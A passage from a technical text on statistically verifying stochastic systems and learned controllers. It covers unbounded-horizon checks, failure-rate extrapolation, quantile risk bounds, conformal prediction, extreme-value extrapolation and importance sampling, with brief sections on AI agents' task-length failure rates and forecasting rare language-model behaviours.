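In an example from Daca and colleagues, half of the runs end up alternating between two states, t and u. A hidden transition from u to the goal, however improbable, would raise the chance of eventually reaching the goal from 0.5 to 1. If every transition has a probability of at least p_min = 0.01, the chance of missing this one after 500 visits to each state is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, which gives slightly more than 99 per cent confidence. The older method, based on the number of states, would require effort equal to 100 raised to a power that grows with the size of the chain.

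A run can pass through many candidates before it reaches an inescapable set, and each is an opportunity for error. The algorithm therefore raises k every time. If δ is the allowed chance of a wrong answer for the run, the i-th candidate needs

kᵢ = (i − log₂ δ) / (−log₂(1 − p_min))

visits to each state. This limits the chance of error at the i-th candidate to δ/2ⁱ, and these shares add up to δ. With p_min and δ both at 0.01, the first candidate needs 528 visits per state and each later one about 69 more.

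The only possible error is to count a run as never reaching the goal state when it would have reached it later. If the goal state is a crash, the expected fraction of crashes is too low by up to δ, so an analyst should add δ to the upper limit of the confidence interval.

The algorithm works best when runs soon reach a small inescapable set. On a communication protocol with more than 40 million states, it took 89 seconds, while PRISM's exact method did not finish within 15 minutes. Larger sets slow it down. On an artificial chain in which every run ends in a ring of states, runs took about 2,500 steps with rings of 5 states and about 178,000 with rings of 500.

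Rarely visited states are as much of a problem, as the vehicle with the kerb shows. Its p_min is 0.2, so few visits should be enough. If the set of deviations 0 to 9 is the tenth candidate and δ is 0.01, k is 52. But the vehicle is at deviation 9 only about once every 350,000 steps, so the algorithm would need about 18 million steps to conclude that this one run will never crash.

It also has to store the states a run has visited, possibly every state in the model, whereas an ordinary sampler keeps only the current one. Budde and colleagues therefore use a simpler check, which looks for single states that lead only to themselves, such as a crash or a parked car. These are easy to recognise, and in most models written for verification they are the only inescapable sets. With this check alone, a simulation of the vehicle with the kerb would never end.

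*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) extends the bound to models with nondeterministic choices and saves time by pooling the visit counts from all runs. Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, extends the idea to requirements such as "every request is eventually answered", which no finite part of a run can prove or refute. A conventional monitor could never give a verdict on 43 of the 97 common specifications in a collection Fischer cites. Fischer's monitor builds a chain from the transitions seen so far and uses it to answer yes or no. Its confidence depends on how much better this chain explains the run than any chain that would reverse the answer. It too needs only p_min, but it judges a single run and doesn't estimate a probability.

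### Why learned controllers rarely fit

A vehicle whose position is a real number almost never returns to exactly the same state, so no candidate forms and the algorithm keeps running. Rounding positions to the nearest centimetre makes states recur, but the chance of leaving a cell then depends on where in the cell the vehicle is. The rounded process is therefore usually no longer a Markov chain, and the proof of the bound no longer applies.

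A recurrent controller has memory that the analyst may not be able to see. For example, a controller could count its steps and turn off the road at step 50,000. An analyst who records only the deviation would see the vehicle visit the same few values thousands of times and wrongly conclude that it can't leave them. Kueffner and colleagues note that all of these methods assume a fully visible state. When part of the state is hidden and the model also leaves choices open, unlimited-horizon problems are undecidable in general, even if the analyst knows the model's structure.

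The value of p_min is also a problem. It can often be read directly from a hand-written model, but nobody knows the probability of the rarest gust on a real road. For 99 per cent confidence, each state must be visited about 4.6/p_min times, which is 4.6 million visits per state if the rarest gust has a one-in-a-million chance. Disturbances drawn from a continuous distribution may have no smallest probability.

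It is usually better to replace the unlimited horizon with a long finite one, such as the vehicle's service life. At ten steps a second, 1,000 hours of driving is 36 million steps, and a single run takes ten hours if each network call takes 1 millisecond. Analysts therefore look for ways to draw conclusions from shorter runs.

### Cutting runs short and restarting them

The simplest way is to stop every run after n steps and report how many are still undecided. The probability of ever crashing then lies between two quantities that the analyst can estimate:

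P(crash within n) ≤ P(crash ever) ≤ P(crash within n) + P(undecided after n).

This works well when most runs end early. In the Racetrack test, with 8 per cent crashes and 8 per cent presumed timeouts, the controller would eventually crash in 8 to 16 per cent of runs if there were no time limit, leaving aside sampling error. For the lane-keeping vehicle, which has no goal, the range at 10,000 steps is 0.0043 to 1, which is too wide to be of much use.

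Restarts split a long run into independent parts, each with the same chance of a crash. The lane-keeping vehicle restarts whenever it returns to the middle of the lane, because its future then has the same probabilities as at the start. A real vehicle restarts when someone parks it and clears the controller's memory. If each drive starts afresh and ends in a crash with probability p, the probability of at least one crash in N drives is exactly 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For a hundred drives of 10,000 steps each, this probability is 0.35.

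The formula holds only if the restart resets everything that affects the vehicle's later behaviour. Returning to the middle of the lane is not enough if the controller's memory still holds traces of the last hour, and switching the vehicle off doesn't repair a worn tyre. Where a full reset is possible, developers can also schedule resets so that the vehicle never drives longer than the tested horizon without one.

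### Extending a measured failure rate

Without restarts, analysts often assume a constant failure rate per step, r, and use the formula from the exact calculation, 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, to estimate the probability of failure within n steps. For the lane-keeping vehicle, an analyst using runs of 10,000 steps would correctly predict a crash probability of about 4 per cent by step 100,000.

Now suppose the controller has a memory unit that drifts, starting at 0 and growing by 0.00002 at every step. Once the unit passes 1, after 50,000 steps, the controller steers less firmly, and the probability of an outward step rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The failure rate per step rises to about 4.8 × 10⁻⁵, more than a hundred times the earlier rate, and the probability of a crash by step 100,000 is about 91 per cent.

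The runs of 10,000 steps look exactly as before, so the analyst still predicts a 4 per cent chance of a crash within 100,000 steps. With 43 crashes in 10,000 runs, as in the previous section, the Clopper-Pearson interval translates into a range of about 3 to 6 per cent for that prediction. The range accounts only for sampling error, so more runs of the same length would not help.

A few full-length runs would reveal the problem. Two hundred runs of 10,000 steps produce about one crash. Twenty runs of 100,000 steps simulate the same total number of steps and produce about 18. If the predicted 4 per cent chance of a crash per full-length run were right, the chance of five or more crashes in twenty such runs would be about one in a thousand.

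To see when the trouble starts, the analyst can plot the failure rate against time:

1. Divide the long runs into stretches of 10,000 steps.
2. For each stretch, count the vehicles still driving at its beginning.
3. Calculate what fraction of them crash before its end.

In the example, this fraction is 0.4 per cent in each of the first five stretches and 38 per cent in each of the last five.

Another check is to start tests from late states. The analyst saves the complete state of a few long runs, including the memory, at step 60,000, and starts many runs of 10,000 steps from there. About 38 per cent of these runs crash. The saved states have to be ones that the controller reaches, and they should come from several long runs, since a single run may be untypical. Plotting the memory also helps, because a unit that is still growing at the end of every short run is a reason to distrust any extension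 of the results to longer horizons. If the simulator is a learned model, its errors can also build up over a long run.

None of these checks can detect a change that occurs after the latest state tested. A vehicle whose memory crossed its threshold at step 200,000 would pass all of them.

### When the average failure rate misleads

A falling failure rate is also easy to misread. Suppose half of all days are calm, with an outward probability of 0.2, and half are windy, with 0.3. The failure rate is constant on any given day, but the average over all vehicles still driving falls because those on windy days crash early, leaving mostly those on calm days. About 19 per cent of runs crash within 10,000 steps. Extrapolating from this figure at a constant rate gives 88 per cent by step 100,000, but the true figure is 52 per cent.

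The evaluation group METR rates AI agents by the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) showed that a constant chance of failure per minute of human time fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. Each agent would then have a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the probability of success. Under this model, agents would also reach an 80 per cent success rate on tasks about a third as long as those they complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the tasks had to be four to six times shorter to reach that rate, so success falls off more gradually with length than a constant chance of failure would imply.

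By 2026 Ord had concluded that AI agents' failure rates decline as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that a decline in the average rate across tasks doesn't show this. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the average can decline even when the rate within each task is constant or rising. The same can happen when a controller's runs on calm and windy days are pooled.

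Zhao addresses this by running the same agent on the same task more than once. If the failure rate is constant within tasks, succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long. If the rate rises during a task, the equivalent single task is less than twice as long, and if the rate falls, it is more than twice as long. Comparing the curve for two successes with the curve for one therefore shows whether the rate rises, falls or stays constant.

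In METR's data, Zhao found no model for which the 95 per cent interval indicated a falling rate. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the intervals indicated a rate that rises or at least doesn't steadily fall. The newer release was less consistent, and none of its ten strongest models showed a clear rise on tasks that people had actually timed. The analysis assumes that an hour-long task is like the first hour of a longer one. If long tasks are harder per minute from the outset, the same data could arise without the rate changing during a task. Settling this would require testing the same task at several lengths.

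### A measured rise in errors

Published measurements of drift in recurrent vehicle controllers seem to be scarce, but language models provide a clear example. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), models received a word at each turn, looked up its number in a list and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, the chance would have been 86 per cent.

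The researchers then did the equivalent of starting from late states. A language model's record of the conversation serves as its memory, so they wrote artificial records with a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with a flawless record, and it fell further as the share of errors rose, so mistakes made further mistakes more likely. Earlier mistakes also reduced the accuracy of larger models, but not of models that reasoned before answering. An analyst therefore has to measure the effect for each system.

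### Why one long run is not many runs

The intervals in the previous section require independent runs. One simulated drive of 1,000,000 steps cut into 100 pieces cannot replace 100 separate drives, because the pieces share the same weather and memory.

If the weather in the earlier example of calm and windy days lasts for the whole drive, there is a 0.33 probability that the day is calm and the vehicle completes all 1,000,000 steps. The analyst then counts 100 safe pieces of 10,000 steps each and uses the rule of three to calculate an upper bound of about 0.03 on the probability of a crash within 10,000 steps. On a random day, that probability is actually 0.19. If the analyst had instead run 100 separate 10,000-step drives on random days, the chance of seeing no crashes would be less than one in a billion.

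Separate runs can also be dependent. Zhao warns that runs launched together may share infrastructure faults, which would make their results more alike and could make the failure rate seem to rise when it doesn't. Zhao therefore also compared runs from different batches, though this doesn't remove an influence that all batches share.

One long run still contains some independent data. Each time a Markov chain leaves a given state, it draws the next state independently of its earlier draws, so the analyst can treat visits to that state as independent trials and estimate its transition probabilities with the Okamoto bound. Daca and colleagues use this to calculate long-run averages, such as the vehicle's average deviation, from a single run that has reached a set of states it cannot leave. If the average is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their formula requires about nine million visits to every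 state to guarantee an error of at most 0.08 with 99 per cent confidence for the vehicle with the kerb. That many visits would take about three trillion steps, because the vehicle so rarely reaches deviation 9.

If the process restarts, the analyst can split a run at the restarts into independent pieces. The original lane-keeping vehicle restarts whenever it returns to the middle of the lane. The vehicle with the drifting memory restarts only if its memory is also back at 0, which never happens unless someone resets it.

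## Bounding how badly a run can go

A failure probability does not show how badly a run failed or how close a successful run came to failing. The lane-keeping vehicle crashes in 0.042 per cent of its 1,000-step runs, and the figure would be the same if all its other runs came within one step of a crash. To capture these differences, an analyst can give each run a numerical score instead of recording only whether it failed.

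### Costs and margins

One kind of score is a total over the run, such as the energy used or the sum of all the deviations. Another is the *margin* by which the run meets its requirement. If the deviation has to stay below 10, the margin is 10 minus the largest deviation in the run. A run whose largest deviation is 7 has a margin of 3, and a crash has a margin of 0.

For more complicated requirements, signal temporal logic builds up the margin from the parts of the formula:

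| Statement | Its margin at a given step |
|---|---|
| the deviation is at most c | c minus the deviation |
| not φ | the margin of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two margins |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two margins |
| always φ | the smallest margin of φ from this step on |
| eventually φ, within n steps | the largest margin of φ from this step to n steps later |

Suppose a requirement says that at every step, the deviation must either be at most 2 or fall to 1 or less within three steps. In one run, the deviations are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 and then 0 for the remaining steps.

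| Step | Deviation | Margin of "at most 2" | Best margin of "at most 1" within three steps | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

From step 8 on, the last column is always 2. The margin of the whole run is the smallest number in that column, −1, so the run violates the requirement. The violation comes from step 3, where the vehicle is at deviation 3 and takes four steps to get back to 1.

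A positive margin of m guarantees that any run differing from this one by less than m at every step also meets the requirement. If the margin is −m, all such runs violate it. The margin measures distance but not lateness. The vehicle in the table scored −1 and was one step late, but a vehicle that went out to deviation 3 and stayed there forever would get the same score. An analyst who cares about delays should score each run by how long the vehicle took to return.

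### A band around the whole distribution

Once every run has a score X, its distribution function F(x) gives the probability that a run scores x or less. The analyst estimates it by F̂(x), the fraction of the k sampled runs that score x or less. In 1956 Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz bounded the largest gap between the two curves, and in 1990 Massart found the best constant for their inequality:

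P( max over x of |F̂(x) − F(x)| > Δ ) ≤ 2e^(−2kΔ²).

Setting the right-hand side to δ gives

Δ = √( ln(2/δ) / (2k) ).

This bound has the same formula as the Okamoto bound, but it covers the probabilities of exceeding every possible threshold at once, not just one probability. Anything the analyst calculates from the band therefore holds at the same confidence level, without any correction for asking several questions.

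Two such quantities describe the bad runs. The *quantile* at level β, which the finance literature calls value-at-risk, is the smallest v such that a run scores v or less with probability at least β. *Conditional value-at-risk* is the average score in the worst 1 − β of runs, which can be calculated from the quantile v as

v + E[max(X − v, 0)] / (1 − β).

The lane-keeping vehicle's largest deviation in a 1,000-step run reaches 6 in 10.3 per cent of runs, so its 0.9-quantile is 6. The average overshoot, counting 0 for runs that don't exceed 6, is 0.036. Dividing by 0.1 and adding 6 gives 6.4, the average largest deviation in the worst tenth of runs.

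To get an upper limit for such a quantity, the analyst takes a share Δ of the sample from the lowest scores and moves it to the highest possible score. For a lower limit, the same share goes from the highest scores to the lowest possible one. With 1,000 runs, Δ is 0.043, and a typical sample gives these intervals:

| Quantity | True value | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the largest deviation | 4.3 | 4.0 to 4.6 |
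| 0.9-quantile | 6 | 5 to 6 |
| Average of the worst tenth | 6.4 | 5.6 to 8.1 |
| 0.99-quantile | 7 | 6 to 10 |
| Probability of a crash | 0.00042 | 0 to 0.043 |

The band is equally wide everywhere, so it is loose in the tail. With 1,000 runs it can't rule out a crash rate of one in a hundred, and ruling that out would take about 20,000 runs. Bounding only the 0.99-quantile takes far fewer. The chance that 299 runs all score below that quantile is at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 per cent, so the largest score among them is an upper limit on the quantile with 95 per cent confidence.

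Some quantiles stay uncertain no matter how many runs there are. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a score that is 1 or 2 with equal probability. Its median is 1, but the upper confidence limit on the median will always be 2, because the runs can't rule out that the probability of a 1 is slightly below one half, which would make the median 2.

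### When the cost has no limit

The mean needs more care than the quantiles because a single extreme run can dominate it. Suppose each run is scored by the sum of its deviations over 1,000 steps, and the true mean of this sum is about 333. A safe maximum for the sum is 10,010, from 1,001 states with a deviation of at most 10 each. With 1,000 runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval for the mean from 0 to about 760, and the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz band gives about 315 to 750. The band's lower limit is close to the true mean, but its upper limit mostly reflects the assumed maximum.

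Budde and colleagues found the same lopsidedness on their 44 benchmarks, where a loose maximum hardly affected the lower limits. The band's intervals were on average 1.7 times narrower than Hoeffding's, and can be at most 2 times narrower.

The textbook normal interval can fail badly because it doesn't take a maximum cost into account. In an example from Budde and colleagues, a run costs 1,000 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise, so the mean cost is 1. The chance that none of 500 runs costs 1,000 is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61. In that case the interval shrinks to the single number 0, as it did for samples without a crash. When they repeated the experiment many times, the interval contained the true mean about 39 per cent of the time.

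In that example the cost has a maximum, so anyone who knows the maximum can use a sound method. Without a maximum, no number of runs is enough to bound the mean cost. If the lane-keeping model had one more outcome, a pile-up with a probability of one in a billion and a cost of a trillion, the mean cost would rise by 1,000, but a sample of 10,000 runs would almost certainly look the same as before. Making the pile-up a thousand times rarer and its cost a million times larger would raise the mean by a million and be even harder to detect. Any finite upper limit calculated from the runs alone would be wrong for some such model.

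A run's total penalty can be unbounded even in a very simple model, if the vehicle can go round a loop any number of times before it reaches its goal and each round adds to the penalty. In a finite Markov chain, the number of states and the smallest transition probability limit how much very long runs can add to the mean, and Budde and colleagues proved that this makes a sound interval possible. But for a chain with five states and a smallest probability of 0.05, the limit only becomes useful for runs of more than 500 million steps.

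If costs can't be negative, the analyst can still get a lower limit on the mean cost by setting the top fraction Δ of the costs to 0 and taking the average. In the benchmarks, the gap between this limit and the true mean shrank by a factor of about 2.6 for every tenfold increase in runs. A lower limit is less useful for safety than an upper limit, because it can show that a controller's mean cost is too high but never that it is low enough.

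### Risk measures for neural controllers

*Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) applied quantiles and tail averages to the margins of learned controllers. It reversed the margin's sign, so that a positive risk means a violation, and estimated the 0.9-quantile and the average of the worst tenth with 95 per cent confidence.

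Their main test used a model racing car that drives down a corridor and around a corner without touching the walls. It senses its surroundings with 21 laser beams. The team trained six networks in a simulator with almost perfect readings, using two training algorithms and two network sizes. They then simulated 50,000 runs of each network with each of three sensor models. The first was the one from training, the second lost five random beams in every run, and the third was a neural network that had learned to imitate readings from the real car. The results for three of the six controllers, in metres, were:

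| Controller | 0.9-quantile, training sensor | 0.9-quantile, lost beams | Worst tenth, lost beams | 0.9-quantile, learned sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.091 | 0.111 | 0.152 | 0.122 |
| 4 | −0.091 | 0.026 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| 6 | −0.050 | 0.030 | 0.078 | 0.055 |

All six controllers looked safe with the training sensor but were unsafe with the learned one. Controller 1, the best with the training sensor, had the highest 0.9-quantile with the learned sensor. With lost beams, controller 4 had the lowest 0.9-quantile of the six, but its worst tenth was worse than that of controllers 5 and 6. With the learned sensor, it fell to fourth place. Cleaveland and colleagues conclude that the poor results in its tail were an early sign of this drop.

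They also tested four controllers for an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. The requirement had the same form as in the worked example, namely that whenever the vehicle gets too close to the pipe or too far from it, the vehicle must return to range within a set time. They ran each controller 5,000 times in a simplified model and 300 times in a detailed physics simulator, at three minutes per run. The simplified model was a better guide here. The controller with by far the highest risk in that model also did worst in the detailed simulator, and the same two controllers did best in both.

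One controller in the detailed simulator had a 0.9-quantile of −6.0 and an average of +8.8 over the worst tenth of runs. Nine runs in ten apparently met the requirement comfortably, while the rest violated it by a wide margin on average. With only 300 runs, the paper's formula gives no finite upper limit for the 0.9-quantile, so these figures are probably better read as estimates than as 95 per cent bounds. The printed formula for the tail average also has β where it needs 1 − β, so at β = 0.9 it would bound the average of the worst nine tenths of runs instead of the worst tenth.

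General-purpose tools gained such measures later. In 2025, Budde and colleagues knew of no statistical model checker that estimated anything except means and probabilities. They added quantiles and tail averages to their tool, modes, using the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz confidence band. In one test on a coupon-collecting problem with 17 billion states, 100 runs were enough to place the 0.3-quantile of the number of draws between 9 and 11.

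Their tail average covers the lowest scores, which are the bad ones if the score is a reward. It has a finite upper limit even when the rewards have no maximum, because it excludes the largest rewards. If the score is a cost, the bad runs have the highest scores, so a cost with no maximum rules out a finite upper limit on the tail average, as it does for the mean.

### Bounding the next run

Sometimes the question concerns only the next run. How far from the middle of the lane will the vehicle get on its next drive? *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began to develop in the 1990s, answers this with very few assumptions:

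1. Make n runs, called calibration runs, and score each one.
2. Choose α, the allowed chance of a wrong prediction.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Predict that the next run will score no more than this.

With 99 calibration runs and α = 0.05, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95. The prediction is right with probability at least 95 per cent because the next run is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 runs, and it exceeds the 95th smallest calibration score only if it ranks in the top five. This argument works for any distribution of scores, provided only that the runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 runs is equally probable. It can fail if conditions change between calibration and use.

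Each of 99 calibration runs of the lane-keeping vehicle has a largest deviation. The 95th smallest of these 99 values is usually 6, and 97.3 per cent of future runs stay within 6. In about 2 per cent of calibration sets, the 95th smallest value is only 5, and more than 10 per cent of future runs exceed 5.

The 95 per cent is thus an average over all the calibration sets the analyst might have drawn. It does not guarantee that at most 5 per cent of future runs will exceed the limit computed from the set they have. For a score with a continuous distribution, more than 5 per cent will exceed the limit for about 45 per cent of calibration sets. To be 95 per cent confident that at most 5 per cent will exceed it, the analyst has to use the second-largest of the 99 scores instead of the fifth-largest.

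Very small values of α require many calibration runs. A guarantee that the next run will exceed the limit with a probability of at most one in a million requires the position (n + 1)(1 − 0.000001) to be no more than n. This means n + 1 must be at least a million, so the analyst needs at least 999,999 calibration runs, and with exactly that many must use the largest score as the limit. With fewer runs, the position lies beyond the end of the list and the method gives no limit.

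Even with 999,999 safe runs, the conformal guarantee is weaker than a bound on the failure probability. By the rule of three, the same runs show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure probability is below three in a million. The two statements are compatible because the conformal guarantee also averages over cases in which a calibration run would have failed and raised the limit. An analyst deciding whether to release a particular controller normally needs the bound on the failure probability.

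### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes. In 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps each, the lane-keeping vehicle reaches deviation 6 in about 103 runs, 7 in about 27, 8 in about 7 and 9 in about 2, and it probably never crashes. Each count is roughly a quarter of the one before. Extending this pattern four more steps, from deviation 6 to a crash, gives 103/4⁴, or 0.4 crashes per 1,000 runs, which is almost exactly the true rate.

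*Extreme value theory* supplies the mathematics for such extrapolations. For many distributions, the part above a high threshold u has approximately the same form:

P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Fitting this formula to the near misses gives the scale σ and the shape ξ. As ξ approaches 0, the formula approaches e^(−y/σ), and the probability falls by the same factor with each unit increase in y, as it does for the vehicle. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavier, so extreme scores are more likely. If ξ is negative, there is a highest possible score.

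A small error in the shape parameter ξ causes a larger error in the estimated crash probability the further out we extrapolate. With 100 near misses above deviation 6, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1. Changing ξ by 0.1 in either direction and refitting σ moves the estimated crash probability from 0.0004 to about 0.0001 or 0.0009. This is still far more precise than the rule of three, which gives an upper limit of 0.003 after 1,000 runs without a crash.

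The extrapolation assumes that crashes are larger deviations on the same tail as the near misses. The vehicle with the kerb from the previous section has the same near misses as the original, up to deviation 9, but can never crash. The extrapolation would still give it a crash probability of 0.0004.

Extrapolation can also underestimate the probability of a crash, which is more dangerous. Suppose the lane is wider, so that a crash happens only at deviation 15. The extrapolated probability of a crash within 1,000 steps is then about four in ten million, which is correct for this controller. But if the vehicle also has a steering fault that occurs once in 100 million steps and throws it off the road from any position, the true probability rises to about one in 100,000, some 25 times the extrapolated value. The fault would almost never appear in 1,000 runs, and the near misses would look the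 same.

An analyst can test part of the assumption by fitting the formula to the mild near misses and predicting the number of severe ones. If a fit to runs that reach deviation 5 or 6 accurately predicts how many reach 8, the tail has kept its shape at least that far. The test can't rule out a kerb at deviation 9 or a rare steering fault, so the analyst also needs to know how the system fails and whether every kind of failure is preceded by smaller deviations.

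Jones and colleagues' *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) applies the same idea to language models to forecast how risks grow with the scale of deployment. It scores each query by its *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model responds with a particular unwanted behaviour. Most tests would count a query that produces the behaviour once in 10,000 answers as safe, but it can serve as a near miss. The method uses extreme-value distributions to forecast the largest elicitation probability when users send many more queries than the developers tested.

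Jones and colleagues leave three tasks to later work: testing how well each distribution fits, modelling whether the test queries capture the tail, and adding uncertainty estimates to the forecasts. They also suggest updating the forecasts during deployment, when the highest elicitation probability so far would show how close a model is to producing the behaviour. The forecasts depend on test queries that resemble later ones, which Jones and colleagues hope past usage will provide for many kinds of risk. A new kind of query that reliably triggers the behaviour would have the same effect as the steering fault, because the earlier data would contain no sign of it.

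## Estimating rare failures by importance sampling

Extrapolating from near misses fails when crashes have a different cause from milder events. In *importance sampling*, the analyst instead changes the probabilities in the simulator so that crashes become common, then weights each run to correct for the change. *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (Jégourel, Legay and Sedwards, 2012) traces the idea to work on the Manhattan Project in the 1940s.

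### The weighted estimator

Let P(ω) be the probability of a run ω in the original model and Q(ω) its probability in the altered model, known as the *proposal*. The weight of the run is

w(ω) = P(ω) / Q(ω),

so a run that the proposal makes a thousand times more common counts for a thousandth. Let z(ω) be 1 if the run crashes and 0 otherwise. After k runs from the proposal, the estimate of the crash probability p is

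p̂ = (1/k) · Σ w(ωᵢ) z(ωᵢ).

This estimate equals p on average. A run ω occurs with probability Q(ω) and contributes z(ω)P(ω)/Q(ω). Q(ω) cancels when these are multiplied, so summing over all runs gives the total probability of crashing runs under the original model, which is p. This holds for any proposal that can produce every crash the original model can produce.

The choice of proposal does affect the variance. The same cancellation shows that the mean square of w·z is p·w̄, where w̄ is the average weight of a crash in the original model. The variance of p̂ is therefore (p·w̄ − p²)/k, and its relative standard error is

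√((w̄/p − 1) / k).

With plain sampling every weight is 1, which gives the earlier formula. If every crash had a weight of p, the error would be zero and a single run would be enough. The proposal that achieves this produces only crashes, in their original proportions. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing p, but the closer another proposal comes to it, the fewer runs the estimate needs.

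### Swapping the probabilities

When the lane-keeping vehicle starts an excursion at deviation 1, the probability that it reaches 10 before 0 is about 2.9 in a million. Plain sampling would need about 35 million excursions to estimate this probability with a relative standard error of 10 per cent.

If we swap the two probabilities, so that the deviation rises with probability 0.8 and falls with probability 0.2, about 75 per cent of excursions crash. Each rise multiplies the weight by 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, and each fall multiplies it by 4. An excursion from 1 to 10 has nine more rises than falls, whatever its path, so every crash has the weight 4⁻⁹, or about 3.8 in a million. The estimate is 0.75 × 4⁻⁹, which is again 2.9 in a million.

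Here w̄/p is 1/0.75, so the relative standard error is √(1/(3k)), and 33 excursions reduce it to 10 per cent. They take about 360 simulated steps, compared with about 58 million for plain sampling. Because all crashes have the same weight, the analyst can use the Clopper-Pearson interval. If 25 of the 33 excursions crash, the interval for the fraction that crash is about 0.58 to 0.89, and multiplying by 4⁻⁹ gives a crash probability of 2.2 to 3.4 in a million per excursion. Multiplying this by the 0.15 excursions per step, which plain sampling can easily measure, gives a failure rate per step.

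This case is ideal because the analyst knows the best proposal almost exactly. Among excursions of the original vehicle that end in a crash, the deviation always rises from 1, rises from 2 with probability 0.84 and from 3 with probability 0.81, and rises from higher values with probability very close to 0.8. Swapping the probabilities of rising and falling nearly reproduces this behavior. With a neural network and a dozen kinds of disturbance, however, nobody knows in advance which combinations of disturbances are most likely to cause a crash.

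### Why long runs are difficult

If the analyst swaps the probabilities for the whole 1,000-step drive instead of for separate excursions, the vehicle leaves the middle almost immediately and crashes after about 16 steps on average. In the original model, a crash is about equally likely at any time during the drive and usually follows hundreds of uneventful steps. The swapped model hardly ever produces these late crashes, which account for most of the true crash probability of 0.00042.

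The weights should correct for this. Each step that the vehicle stays at 0 multiplies the weight by 4, so the few runs that stay there for many steps have very large weights. But a sample of 10,000 runs usually contains too few of them. All 10,000 runs crash, but the estimate is typically about 0.000006, which is about 70 times too low. Only about one such sample in 400 gives at least half the true value. The estimator is still unbiased because very rare samples give far higher estimates, which raise the average to the true value.

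The weight of a run is a product with one factor per step, so small mismatches between the proposal and the original distribution multiply. If the proposal raises the probability of an outward step only from 0.2 to 0.25, the mean squared weight grows by 1.3 per cent per step. It is 1.14 after 10 steps, 3.8 after 100 and about 570,000 after 1,000. A million weighted runs of 1,000 steps then give about as precise an estimate as two unweighted ones. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) notes that the variance grows roughly exponentially with the dimension of the problem, which increases with the horizon.

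A better proposal for a long drive changes very little until the vehicle is already in trouble. We can calculate the ideal one from the recursion for x(i, k), the probability of a crash within k steps from deviation i. At deviation i with k steps left, the ideal probability of a rise is

0.2 · x(i + 1, k − 1) / x(i, k).

With 1,000 steps left, this value is 0.2008 in the middle of the lane, 0.62 at deviation 5 and 0.80 at deviation 8. The proposal distribution for long runs should therefore depend on the state.

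### Checking the weights

Analysts commonly check a weighted estimate in three ways:

- The *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², equals the number of runs if all weights are equal and falls to 1 if a single run dominates.
- The largest weight, as a share of the total, shows how much the estimate depends on one run.
- Repeating the whole estimate with fresh random numbers shows how much it varies.

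When the vehicle's probabilities are swapped throughout the drive, the effective sample size is usually below 100 out of 10,000, a clear warning that the estimate may be unreliable.

The effective sample size depends on which runs are included. Of the 33 swapped excursions, the 8 that return to the middle each have a weight of 4 and dominate the total weight, so the effective sample size over all 33 is only 8. But those 8 excursions add nothing to the estimate of the crash probability. Over the 25 crashes alone, the effective sample size is 25, which better indicates the estimate's precision.

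Each of the three checks can miss some errors. Repeated estimates for the swapped 1,000-step drive mostly fall between four and ten in a million, so they agree reasonably well with one another, but all are far too low.

The other two checks can also miss a serious error. Suppose a steering fault causes a crash in one excursion in 100,000, which raises the true probability to about 12.9 in a million. If the proposal swaps the rises and falls but leaves the fault as rare as before, the fault will almost certainly not occur in 33 excursions. All the observed crashes have the same weight and repeated estimates agree, but the result is 2.9 in a million, less than a quarter of the true value. The checks miss the error because they use only the runs that occurred. Importance splitting can miss the same kind of failure.

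*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies rare outputs of language models, calls this problem *under-coverage*. Under-coverage can produce extremely large weights or make the estimate collapse, even when the proposal makes failures more frequent. Jégourel and colleagues similarly warned in 2012 that a proposal might produce one particular failing run repeatedly, which would look like success but lead to gross errors and overconfidence.

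### Limiting the weights

One safeguard is *defensive sampling*, which draws each run from the new proposal with probability α and from the original model otherwise. Any given run then has at least 1 − α times its probability under the original model, so no weight exceeds 1/(1 − α), which is 2 when α = 0.5. The simulator has to make this choice once for the whole run. If it chooses again at every step, the limit of 2 applies to each step, and the limit for a drive of 1,000 steps is 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

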